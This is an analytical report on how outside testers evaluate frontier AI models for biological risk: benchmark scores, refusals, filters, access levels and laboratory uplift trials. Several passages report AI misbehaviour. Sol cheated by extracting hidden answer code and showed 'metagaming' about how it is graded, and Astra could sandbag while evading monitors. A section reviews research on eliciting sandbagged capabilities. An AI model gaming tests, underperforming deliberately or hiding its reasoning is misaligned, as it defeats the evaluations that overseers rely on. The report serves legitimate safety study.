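Outsiders wrote many of the tests, but much of their work concerns the lower thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic both use SecureBio's virology questions as evidence about such thresholds, High for OpenAI and CB-1 for Anthropic. A strong score on those questions now confirms what both companies already assume.

SecureBio does some work nearer the higher thresholds. It gave Astra protein design tasks and had it rebuild published biological AI tools. It also concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could substantially help some actors, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, though the model had important limits in judgment. That conclusion goes beyond help for novices but does not cover novel weapons. OpenAI relied on its own tests to decide that neither model needed Critical treatment.

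A later correction shows that little depended on SecureBio's numbers. Eight weeks after the launch, Infobae reported, OpenAI lowered one of SecureBio's scores for Astra from 61.6% to 59.2% because the original run had used web search and the comparison runs had not. The change did not affect the four tests behind OpenAI's verdict on Critical.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December, gives a second set of dates for a biology test, after those for GPT-5.5. SecureBio received access on 26 October, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. It found mixed changes rather than "a distinct step change". Because this result compares the new model with models that were already highly capable, it does not show that the new one is safe. SecureBio considered its finding about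 the model's safeguards the most important.

One newer outside test comes closer to addressing the second half of OpenAI's definition of Critical. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes how Sequitur Research used harmless organisms to measure how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out on its own. The test is labelled exploratory.

The Mythos 5.1 card has a section on outside testing of autonomy but none on outside testing of chemical and biological risk. Anthropic did bring outside experts into its own exercises, and Dyno graded one of the automated tests.

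Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 with a safety report that Mowshowitz called "robust" in *AI #190*, before he had analysed it. Google and other developers set their own thresholds, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's verdicts don't apply to their models. Outside testing of safeguards covers more companies, and SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how released models from ten developers respond to hazardous and harmless biology prompts.

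### The case for relying on internal tests

Developers' staff can work with a model for much longer than outsiders. Anthropic tests several versions during training and bases its final judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It can use versions without safeguards and spend weeks organising an expert exercise. It ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, and says that outside testers' input contributes to its decisions.

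Outside testers with little time may also decline to support a claim of absence. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception and sabotage. It found low rates of misbehaviour but said they were not substantial evidence either way, because the window was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested. If biology testers took the same view of a short test, only the developer would reach a verdict.

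But the developer also chooses the tests, sets the thresholds and has a product to release. SecureBio points out that companies don't have to act on what outside testers find. OpenAI replaced two of its three Critical tests in the card for its most capable model, although it said it had started work on the replacements before testing Astra.

Longer access does not solve every problem. Anthropic called its automated tests necessary but not sufficient, and wrote that getting the most scientific help out of a model is error-prone even for researchers with long experience of it. It responded by giving Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 stricter biology safeguards than weaker models such as Opus 5, without conceding that either had reached CB-2. If either has reached it, those safeguards should limit some of the damage.

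## What biology testing fits into a week?

In a week, a well-prepared outside team can run several large sets of biology questions, test a model on a dozen tasks with tools, and have a few scientists question it for a day or so each. The team can't also build a new test or find out whether the model helps people in a laboratory. The best example is SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because the group published the dates of its access and detailed results.

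### Four sets of questions

SecureBio gave the model each set of questions at least ten times, which comes to more than 3,000 answers for the Virology Capabilities Test alone. The table shows the results for the later of the two checkpoints, with OpenAI's biology filters off.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Score | Refused | Compared with earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology, including questions with images | 52.0% | None | Highest score SecureBio had recorded |
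| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | None | Below Claude Opus 4, which refused over half the questions |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on pathogens of high concern | 64.7% | 0.1% | Below Opus 4, which refused over 90%, and GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
| World Class Biology | Advanced knowledge that only a handful of experts have | 53.2% | 4.9% | Below GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4, which each refused about 16% |

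A score of 52% is better than it looks, because each question in the first three tests comes with a list of statements, and the model has to pick out all the true ones and none of the false ones. The lists have four to ten statements, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who used the same tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Someone guessing at random would get a ten-statement question right about once in a thousand tries. Human experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look up anything, but could not ask an AI model or a colleague.

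GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who took the virology test. It also outscored every expert on the other three sets, except for one who answered only two World Class Biology questions. Many experts answered only some of the questions, often those in their own field, so the comparison is with specialists in the subject being tested.

This part of the assessment worked well. The model refused almost no questions, its scores barely changed from run to run, and SecureBio could say with confidence that the later checkpoint had expert-level written knowledge of practical virology. The results are less useful for comparing GPT-5.5 with earlier models. Opus 4's higher score on the pathogen test is based on less than a tenth of the questions. The three OpenAI models that did better on World Class Biology may have known more than GPT-5.5, or they may have refused some of the questions they would have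 got wrong.

### Tasks with tools

SecureBio called the results of its two agentic benchmarks strong but "less conclusive". One of the benchmarks, ABC-Bench, has three tasks: designing DNA fragments to a specification, solving a problem about DNA order screening, and programming a laboratory robot. GPT-5.5 did at least as well as GPT-5.4 on all three but set no record. SecureBio's reviewers saw good biological reasoning alongside simple mistakes, such as wrong indentation in a computer script. The model also refused all or part of the screening task in 23% of runs.

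GPT-5.5 also beat the median human expert on ABC-Bench, but this is weaker evidence than the same result on the virology questions. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found that experts averaged only 20% to 33% on the benchmark's three tasks, and they suspect that the format held the experts back. The experts had to solve every task by writing code, although many biologists would normally use dedicated design software or work by hand. Liu and colleagues corrected simple slips, such as bad indentation, in the experts' scripts before marking them. If SecureBio did not do the same for GPT-5.5, such slips would have lowered the model's score but not the experts'.

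The other benchmark, ABLE, has nine tasks in which a model plans and carries out a protein design project with specialised biological AI tools. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on it but got no results for seven, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, because content filtering blocked every task. SecureBio therefore probably got data on GPT-5.5 only because the filters were switched off.

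But the model itself still refused most runs on most of the tasks. SecureBio ran each task at least 20 times instead of the usual ten, presumably to collect more usable answers. The refusals also made scoring harder, because the model sometimes said it would not help and then did part of the work. SecureBio's corrected score leaves out any run that contains a refusal, even if the model earned points in it. Every run of the planning task contained a refusal, so none could be counted. The uncorrected score includes points earned in runs with refusals but treats a plain refusal as a failure. After the correction, SecureBio judged the model to be on a par with other leading models, but warned that it was hard to conclude much from so few runs.

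Even with a full set of runs, SecureBio would have measured how well the model performs separate steps rather than a whole project. ABLE gives the model the correct answers from earlier steps where it needs them, so a mistake in one step does not carry over into the next. Cai and colleagues suggest multiplying the success rates of the eight practical steps to estimate how often a model would complete all of them. The estimate is about 3% for Gemini 3 Pro, the only model to get a perfect score at least once on every step. A person working with the model could check and repeat failed steps, so their success rate may be much higher.

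### Three scientists and 22 hours

The three SecureBio scientists used their roughly 22 hours of conversation with the model to find out how willing it was to answer hazardous questions and how much it knew.

The refusals hindered the second goal. Two of the scientists could not assess the model's knowledge of their own areas of virology because it refused to go into detail. On other subjects, it gave focused and accurate answers. SecureBio also had difficulty comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 because their safeguards differed.

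The conversations still turned up things that the benchmarks had missed. The model misread a published paper and defended its reading through several more questions, until the scientist pointed out the error. A benchmark that accepts one answer per question can record a wrong answer, but it can't show whether the model will keep defending it. This is a serious weakness for a novice, who would probably not notice the mistake, while an expert might lose only a few minutes.

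SecureBio's judgement on safeguards was more tentative. The model usually gave general or less risky answers to hazardous requests, but some of those answers still contained sensitive information, and its refusals were not always firm. SecureBio did not systematically test how well the safeguards would hold up against a determined user. That is a large job, since the later test of GPT-5.6's safeguards took a month.

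SecureBio concluded that the model's ability to help experts with sophisticated planning remained "a critical biosecurity consideration". Eight days were enough to support this warning, because the scientists had seen the model reason at a high level. The opposite conclusion would have had much weaker support after so little time.

### The work done beforehand

SecureBio could do so much in eight days because it had spent far longer preparing. For ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists who could also program, checked their qualifications, and gave them up to five hours for each task. The experts put in 175 hours. For ABLE, 11 specialists worked up to seven hours each. They covered only three of its nine tasks, so it is unknown how a human expert would score on the other six.

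Testers can collect human results without the new model, so they can finish this work before the access window opens. If testing the model requires a test that doesn't exist yet, someone has to write the questions, have other experts check them, and recruit people to answer them. In a post published by METR (2026), an organiser of a large laboratory trial estimated that the Virology Capabilities Test had cost about $0.4 million to develop, which is more than any team could sensibly spend in a week.

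Changing a test may also make old and new scores incomparable. SecureBio used 322 virology questions for GPT-5.5, while a version released on 24 July 2026 has 279. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a result on only the 107 that need no images, and warns readers not to treat it as a score on the whole test.

Technical failures can use up the rest of a short window. When Cai and colleagues ran ABLE, two models often stopped before using any tools. One of them, DeepSeek V3.2, averaged 0.29 out of 1 on the task of producing new protein variants with design software, but 0.97 when Cai and colleagues left out the runs that had stopped early. The human experts averaged 0.86, so DeepSeek appears either far worse than the experts or slightly better, depending on whether those runs are included.

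The higher figure probably comes from only about three of the ten runs, so it is unreliable. But the lower one is misleading about risk, since a person whose AI model stopped halfway could tell it to continue. To find and fix such a fault, a tester has to read the transcripts, work out what went wrong, change the harness and repeat the runs. To compare the model fairly with older ones, the tester may have to rerun those too.

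Liu and colleagues found a similar problem when OpenAI's o4-mini wrote scripts for a laboratory robot. In simulation, the model often failed to check its scripts. It did better with a real robot because a person passed it each error message, and it corrected the script. All three attempts at a routine DNA assembly then succeeded.

### The case for a short test

If the test suite is ready and runs properly, a tester may need only days to learn most of what it can reveal. SecureBio finished its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, probably because it puts every model through the same process. Its public dashboard has scores for models from nine companies over more than three years, all tested with identical configurations so that readers can compare them. With that much history, a tester can quickly see whether a new model is a small improvement or something unusual.

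Running the same questions for another two weeks would add little. The METR post also notes that many benchmark scores rise and fall together across subjects. If so, even a partial suite may give a fair idea of the rest. A week is probably enough if the goal is only to rank a new model against earlier ones.

The argument is weaker when the purpose is to rule out danger. Benchmarks could help with that when models scored below human experts, because a model that knew less than a trained virologist was unlikely to replace one. Models now beat the experts on most of these tests. It is still unclear how much they would help a real person with real equipment, and running the same tests for more days would not settle that.

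Zhang and colleagues tried to answer part of it by giving SecureBio's questions and several other tests to 57 novices. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert results, the novices with AI also beat the experts. Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people failed to get the best out of the models even on a computer, without the manual work that a laboratory requires.

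### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest published laboratory trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

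Participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus, but used harmless and unconnected materials. Three of them, covering cell culture, DNA cloning and virus production, made up the core sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is too small to show that either group did better.

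Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI making success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely, although the researchers put the chance of some benefit at about 86%.

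Other results also point to modest help. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at cell culture, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, possibly because a video shows beginners what to do with their hands.

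These findings are a reason not to treat benchmark scores as a direct measure of danger. Before the trial, a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. Both predictions were too high, and the expected gap between the groups did not appear.

The trial does not prove that the models were harmless, either. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, and with the rates they got, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core sequence. Many participants also made limited use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. More practised users might have got further, and newer models might have helped more.

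### Why this could not happen before a launch

The laboratory sessions alone lasted longer than any dated access window for biology. Before the sessions began, the team had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval, recruit participants and train them in laboratory safety. According to the METR post, the project took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, whereas developers typically have "days or few weeks" between finishing a model and planning its release.

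An experienced team with its own laboratory could shorten the preparation and add another model to the trial fairly cheaply, but it could do much less to shorten the eight weeks. More computers or staff would not help, because cells take time to grow, beginners take time to learn, and failed experiments have to be started again.

Developers also release new models before a trial this long can finish. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as soon as they came out, in the seventh and eighth weeks. That suited a study of the best AI available at the time, but it would not work for a developer that wanted to assess one particular checkpoint, which would probably be out of date before the last session. The developer would also have to give dozens of members of the public an unreleased model with its safety classifiers off, as they were in this trial, and risk misuse or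 leaks.

As a compromise, the METR post proposes that researchers run large trials about every six months and use the results to check whether the quicker benchmarks are reliable. Developers would still benchmark each new model before launch. The author accepts that this works only when a developer can tighten safeguards after release, so it would not protect against a model whose weights are already public.

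### Smaller trials

A much smaller laboratory study could come closer to fitting into a week. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to complete a harmless three-day task. Three of the five people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without.

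A team that already had volunteers and approvals could perhaps repeat such a study within ten days. But the result would depend on one or two people, and the researchers did not claim statistical significance. They valued the study mainly for what they learned by watching people get stuck, and they warned that work like this can take months to plan and run.

Trials on a computer are easier to arrange, but they still take time. Zhang and colleagues needed two months for a group of ten people to work through the written questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Developers can start before outside testers receive anything. Anthropic ran novice trials in its own evaluations of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and Zhang and colleagues write that the results contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier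 Language Models* (2026) lists what appears to be the Claude 4 trial, with an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. So some uplift trials take place before a launch, but the developer runs them, and they are too small or too far from real laboratory work to replace a study like Hong's.

The times below are taken from the cases above where figures are available. The times for running ready-made benchmarks and for building a new one are estimates.

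| Type of test | Time needed | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made static benchmark | Hours to a few days | Does the model know more than experts about practical laboratory problems? |
| Ready-made agentic benchmark | Several days, or more if many runs fail or end in refusals | Can the model carry out separate computer-based steps of a biology project? |
| Questioning by experts | About 22 hours of expert time for GPT-5.5 | How well does the model reason in a specialist's own field? |
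| Ready-made refusal test, such as BioTIER with its 542 prompts | Hours to a few days | Does this version refuse hazardous requests and answer harmless ones? |
| Determined attempts to get round the safeguards | More than a month for the GPT-5.6 family | Would the safeguards stop a persistent attacker? |
| New human baseline | 175 hours of expert work for ABC-Bench, plus recruitment | How does the model's score compare with that of trained people? |
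| New benchmark | Probably months | Does the model have an ability that existing tests do not cover? |
| Uplift trial on a computer | Two months for one group of ten | Do novices give better answers with the model than without it? |
| Small laboratory pilot | Three days per attempt, after what can be months of planning | Where do novices get stuck, and does the model seem to help? |
| Large laboratory trial | Eight weeks of sessions, and over a year in total | How much more often do novices complete laboratory work with the model? |

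## What can filters, refusals and limited interfaces hide?

A tester with plenty of time can still get a misleadingly low score, because the test measures the model together with everything the developer puts around it. A filter may block the questions, the model may refuse them, or the software that connects the model to its tools may be poor. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI describes its own results and those of its outside partners as a lower bound. It says that more prompting, further training, longer runs or different software could bring out behaviour not seen in testing.

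Most of these limits make a model look less capable than it is. Some mainly make the score less certain, and a faulty test environment can raise the score.

| Limit | Likely effect on a capability score | Access that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| System-level filter | Too low, often zero on the most hazardous tasks | The same model with its filters off |
| Trained refusals | Too low, by an amount that varies from task to task | A helpful-only version |
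| Weak harness | Too low on tasks with tools, or too high if the model can exploit a fault | The developer's best harness and advice on using it |
| Low reasoning effort | Too low | The highest setting the model has |
| Rate limits | Less certain, with a risk of missing rare successes | A higher quota |
| Hidden reasoning text | Score unchanged, but the reason for a failure or success is unclear | The raw chain of thought |
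| No probabilities | Less certain for the same number of attempts | The probability of each possible next piece of text |
| No further training | Too low if ordinary prompts do not bring out an ability | Permission to train the model on the tester's own examples |

### The same checkpoint with and without refusals

SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was close to a controlled experiment, because the launch candidate refused the DNA-screening task even with OpenAI's filters off, while the railfree version of the same checkpoint set a record on it. The railfree version found an already known approach in the large majority of its attempts. SecureBio noted that this approach would be inconvenient for a malicious actor to carry out in practice, so the real danger is smaller than readers might infer from the record score.

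Turning off the filters was therefore not enough to measure this ability. The record shows that Sol can do the task, but not how far it is ahead of other leading models with safeguards, because they refused the task too.

Refusals mattered much less on ReproBAIT, SecureBio's test of rebuilding published biological AI tools. Sol recovered an average of 82% of the original tools' published performance. OpenAI reports 85% for the railfree version, but the difference may just be variation between runs. On ABLE's protein design tasks, Sol had the best results of any model on everything it attempted, but it refused the planning steps. Testers therefore can't use the effect of refusals on one task to correct the score on another.

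On SecureBio's four sets of written questions, Sol's strongest configurations scored 53.5% in virology, 60.0% in molecular biology, 68.4% on human pathogens and 68.3% on World Class Biology. The launch candidate beat every human expert on all four sets and set records on all but the pathogen questions. Its largest gain over GPT-5.5 was about nine percentage points, on World Class Biology. That gain is measured against a GPT-5.5 score of 59.7%, not the 53.2% scored by the checkpoint SecureBio tested in April.

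SecureBio's scientists used the railfree version of Sol for their conversations with it. With GPT-5.5, refusals had kept two of them from assessing their own fields. They found Sol's answers to highly technical questions concise and refined, but thought it still needed human input because its judgement was limited. According to OpenAI's summary, Sol also planned and carried out a long scientific task, keeping a structured record and coordinating other AI agents.

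A helpful-only version lacks part of the launch candidate's training, so the two may differ in more than their refusals. Any other differences are unlikely to explain the gap between an outright refusal and a record score, but they could easily account for a few points on ReproBAIT.

SecureBio asks for railfree versions to learn what someone could do after getting round the safeguards. A reader could fairly object that such a version's score overstates what customers can do, because they never receive it.

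### How to score a refused question

Testers who have no helpful-only version must decide how to score refusals. Suppose a model answers a share *c* of all questions correctly and refuses a share *r*. Counting refusals as wrong gives a score of *c*. Counting them as right gives *c* + *r*, and leaving them out gives *c* / (1 − *r*).

How refusals are counted can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI has a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and uses 80% as its threshold. GPT-5.4 scored 65% with refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% with refusals counted as right. If refusals and evasive answers account for the whole difference, leaving them out gives about 80%, almost exactly the threshold.

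A second comparison is between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's restricted biology model, which has the same weights. Infobae reported the results from OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). On a test of biological risk knowledge, also made with Gryphon, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right. Because the weights are the same, the 15-point difference does not reflect a difference in what the models know. With refusals counted as correct, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0%, above the 80% threshold.

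Counting refusals as correct is the safer choice for a developer trying to rule out a danger, because it gives the highest score the model could have reached. But this works only when refusals are fairly rare. If a model refuses 90% of the questions, this method gives it at least 90% regardless of its ability, so the test can't rule out the danger.

How often a model refuses can also depend on who is asking and when. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more often for users flagged as potentially high risk. A biosecurity tester sends the kind of request that might get an ordinary account flagged, so the tester needs to know which setting applies. SecureBio has found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. In early November 2026, the share of harmless biology prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37%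 to 57%.

### A filter can hide a weak safeguard

When a request fails, a tester may not be able to tell whether the filter or the model stopped it. For example, SecureBio tested a single checkpoint of GPT-6.2 Astra in several configurations. With all production safeguards on, it refused the DNA-screening task every time. With the filters off, an early variant rarely refused the task, although GPT-6 Astra had refused it under similar conditions.

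SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. A tester with access only to the production version would have concluded that the safeguards worked and missed that the model itself had largely stopped refusing. Anyone who later got past the filter would then have met few refusals.

### Harness, tools and reasoning effort

A harness seems to make little difference to scores on written questions. SecureBio ran Sol both with and without Codex, OpenAI's software for running its models as agents. Without Codex, Sol scored about 54% in virology, 60% in molecular biology and 68% on World Class Biology. After rounding, these scores match the best results in OpenAI's card.

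Access to a tool such as web search can matter more. Astra's World Class Biology score fell by 2.4 points when OpenAI corrected it for web search, and even the original score was well below Sol's 68%. OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, so it would be surprising if Astra knew less biology than its predecessor. More refusals or different settings might explain Astra's lower score, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

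The harness matters most in long tasks, where it can distort the result in either direction. METR (2026) estimated Sol's time horizon on software tasks, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust and believes the prompts in a harness can affect how often a model cheats.

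Automated biology tasks can have the same problem as this test, which was not about biology. If a model can find the scorer's answers, it can get a high score without being able to do the work. If the tester then marks every such attempt as a failure, the score may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without the answers. If there is time, the tester could fix the fault and run the tasks again to see which ones the model can solve.

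Low reasoning effort should normally lower a model's test score. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it tests for disallowed content at the lowest reasoning setting customers use, because that reflects the vast majority of use. This makes sense for measuring everyday behaviour, but a test of dangerous capability should assume that a determined user will choose the highest setting. On GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark of biological data analysis, OpenAI reports that Sol solved 28.7% of problems at the highest reasoning level and 31.5% in its separate Pro mode, so even a tester who picks the highest level may miss a little of what the model can do.

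### When the answer format hides progress

A test's answer format can have a similar effect. In spring 2025, OpenAI tested o3 on an early version of SecureBio's virology questions, asking the model to choose one correct answer from a list. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at practical virology.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) report in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that o3 scored 44% and o1 35% when SecureBio later tested both models in its harder, select-all format. They suggest that 59% may have been close to the highest score the easier format allowed. The two sets of questions also differed slightly, but this seems unlikely to explain the nine-point gap.

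The easier format raised both scores while hiding the difference between them. It can also make a comparison with human experts unfair, because SecureBio's experts answered in the harder format and a model that only has to choose one answer has an advantage over them. SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 report, so OpenAI had not ignored an available standard. OpenAI now uses the harder format. The experts averaged 22.1% on it, and Sol scored 55.5% in OpenAI's own run.

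### Quotas, probabilities and reasoning text

A developer may limit how many requests a tester can send per minute or per day. Charnock and colleagues warn that such rate limits may prevent statistically significant results. The limits don't bias the average score, but they can hide an ability that appears only occasionally. Such an ability matters because an attacker who can recognise a good answer may need the model to succeed only once. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, ten attempts have only a 40% chance of producing at least one success, while sixty have a 95% chance.

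Seeing a model's probabilities can reduce the number of attempts a tester needs. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text and then picks one. If testers can see those numbers, a single request may show that the model has a 10% chance of giving the correct answer. Otherwise, they would have to ask the question dozens of times to estimate that chance. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest that access to probabilities can partly make up for a short testing period. It probably helps less with models that reason at length before answering, because the final probabilities depend on that reasoning, which may differ the next time.

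The raw chain of thought can help explain a score, though it doesn't change it. It may show that a model knew the answer but withheld it, or that the model misunderstood the task. OpenAI also uses it to look for "metagaming", in which a model thinks about how someone will grade or monitor its answer. Sol did this more often than GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. OpenAI says that when such reasoning affects the model's behaviour, the test has much the same problem as one whose questions the model saw in training. An outside tester who sees only the final answers is unlikely to notice this.

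### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues divide model access by how much of the system a tester can see. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and some ability to train it. White-box access lets testers read and change the model's internal activity and train it however they choose.

They use these to build three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which also cover information and time. Each level includes everything in the one before. They match the levels to three standards in the EU's code of practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their own reading of the code, and they acknowledge that others may read it differently.

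| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Several checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the raw chain of thought, and control over whether filters are on | The system prompt, broad topics in the training data, basic statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
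| AL2 (grey-box) | Training on the tester's own data, probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, the filters' responses | Detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 (white-box) | All internal activity, training towards any objective, full access to the filters | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days | Exceptional jumps, or launches that depend on the results |

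SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 fell short even of AL1, because it had only six weekdays and no helpful-only version. Its access to GPT-6.2 Astra was closer to AL1. It received a railfree version, and 15 weekdays passed between its first access and its final report. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol covered much of the model access in AL1, but METR's list of what it received does not include probabilities or a right to train the model.

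OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes some grey-box access, including details of how safeguards were built, known weaknesses and the scores that filters assigned to requests. This helped the institutes look for gaps in the safeguards, which is different from measuring what the model knows. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside tester had yet tried white-box access to a closed model. OpenAI's November agreements may change that, though none covers biology.

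Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access can't simply replace another. Extra information can't show a tester what is happening inside a model. Deeper access usually takes more time to use, which is a serious limitation for biology tests that last about a week. A helpful-only version is useful on the first day because testers can run the same questions on it, but permission to train the model may be of little use to a team that has never done so with that developer's systems.

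### How much further training recovers

Refusal training is only one reason an ability may not appear in a test. A model may also sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. Researchers imitate this to study how well testers can recover hidden abilities. They train a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password, so they know its real ability, and then try to restore its performance without the password.

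In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) studied eleven such models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They closed 94% to 101% of the gap between each model's accuracy when it answered honestly and when it underperformed by adjusting part of its internal activity to resemble that of an honest reference. Further training did about as well.

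Some simpler ways of altering internal activity often failed because the lock works like a switch. Accuracy stayed low until the adjusted value came close to the honest one. A tester who tried a small adjustment and saw no improvement could wrongly conclude that the model had no hidden ability.

Le and colleagues worked out the adjustment on school science questions and then used it to recover hazardous knowledge, which is their most useful result for biology. Testers might therefore need little or no hazardous material to recover such knowledge from a model. But the right adjustment depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance, so testers who don't know the cause may have to try several. Testers also need a reference without the underperformance, which may be hard to obtain for a new model.

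Further training does not need many examples either. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as a strong method that can recover hidden ability from a small number of correct answers. In its experiments, 400 general-knowledge questions were set aside for training and tuning, and an outside team could easily prepare that many before its access began.

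Real cases may be harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they have developed or something they have inferred from context. The study had only ten test models and one team of investigators, too few to estimate how often testers would succeed. The investigators also explored several promising methods only after the exercise, when they knew which models were underperforming. All of these experiments rely heavily on questions with clear answers, while much of the biology that worries experts involves open-ended planning.

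Training can also make a score too high if it teaches the model something new. A few hundred general-knowledge questions are unlikely to teach a model virology, but a large set of expert laboratory answers might. If customers can train the model or download its weights, the higher score is still relevant because an attacker could do the same training. If they can't, the score better indicates what the model could do after a leak than what a customer can do with it now.

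Developers have begun to report on deliberate underperformance in their own models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected when the company pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI stressed that its findings on evasion came largely from tests in which it had told the model to do this, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The findings are evidence that the model can hide an ability, but not that it did so in a biology test. They still make the chain of thought a less reliable check on a low score, and OpenAI called for methods that examine more than the chain of thought.

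### Why developers limit access, and what could help

Developers have good reasons to limit testers' access. A dishonest tester could misuse a helpful-only model even if it never leaked. If records of how testers got past a filter leaked, they could help an attacker. Access to a model's output probabilities can reveal details of its size and design, and someone with white-box access might be able to reconstruct some of its weights. Outside testers often work for several competing developers, so they might accidentally pass on trade secrets. Supervising them also takes time from staff who may be busy with the launch.

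Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. The model can stay on the developer's servers while testers use selected internal tools through a controlled connection. Developers can also give testers accounts that expire automatically, log everything they do, and let each tester see only what their task requires. For the most sensitive work, testers could come to the developer's offices. One staff member could handle communication with testers to reduce the burden on everyone else.

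Some of the more ambitious proposals are not ready. Secure enclaves (protected computing environments) could let testers examine a model without exposing its secrets, but they still require all parties to be online at the same time. Cryptographic methods that prove a result without revealing the underlying data are still too inefficient for very large computations. The simplest improvements, such as a higher quota, a helpful-only version or the raw chain of thought, require neither technology. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" with existing technical and legal safeguards.

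Confidentiality agreements can also limit what testers report. METR signed one to test GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR said it understood the review to be a check for confidential information, and that its conclusions did not change as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

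## Do results from a pre-release checkpoint hold for the released model?

Even an undistorted score applies only to the checkpoint the testers had, and customers may get a different version. Scores on biological knowledge probably carry over fairly well, but findings about refusals can go out of date within days, because a developer can adjust a model's refusals right up to launch, possibly in response to the testers' findings. The evidence for both claims is thin, since few testers or developers have published results comparing the tested and released versions.

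### What can change before launch

Further training changes the model itself and is the change most likely to raise its capability. Refusal training also changes the model, but mainly affects what it will answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* is unusually helpful here because OpenAI ran several tests both before and after adding its safety measures.

| Test of GPT-4.5 | Before safety measures | After safety measures |
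|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | 0% to 59%, depending on the stage | 0% on every stage |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 18% | 18% |
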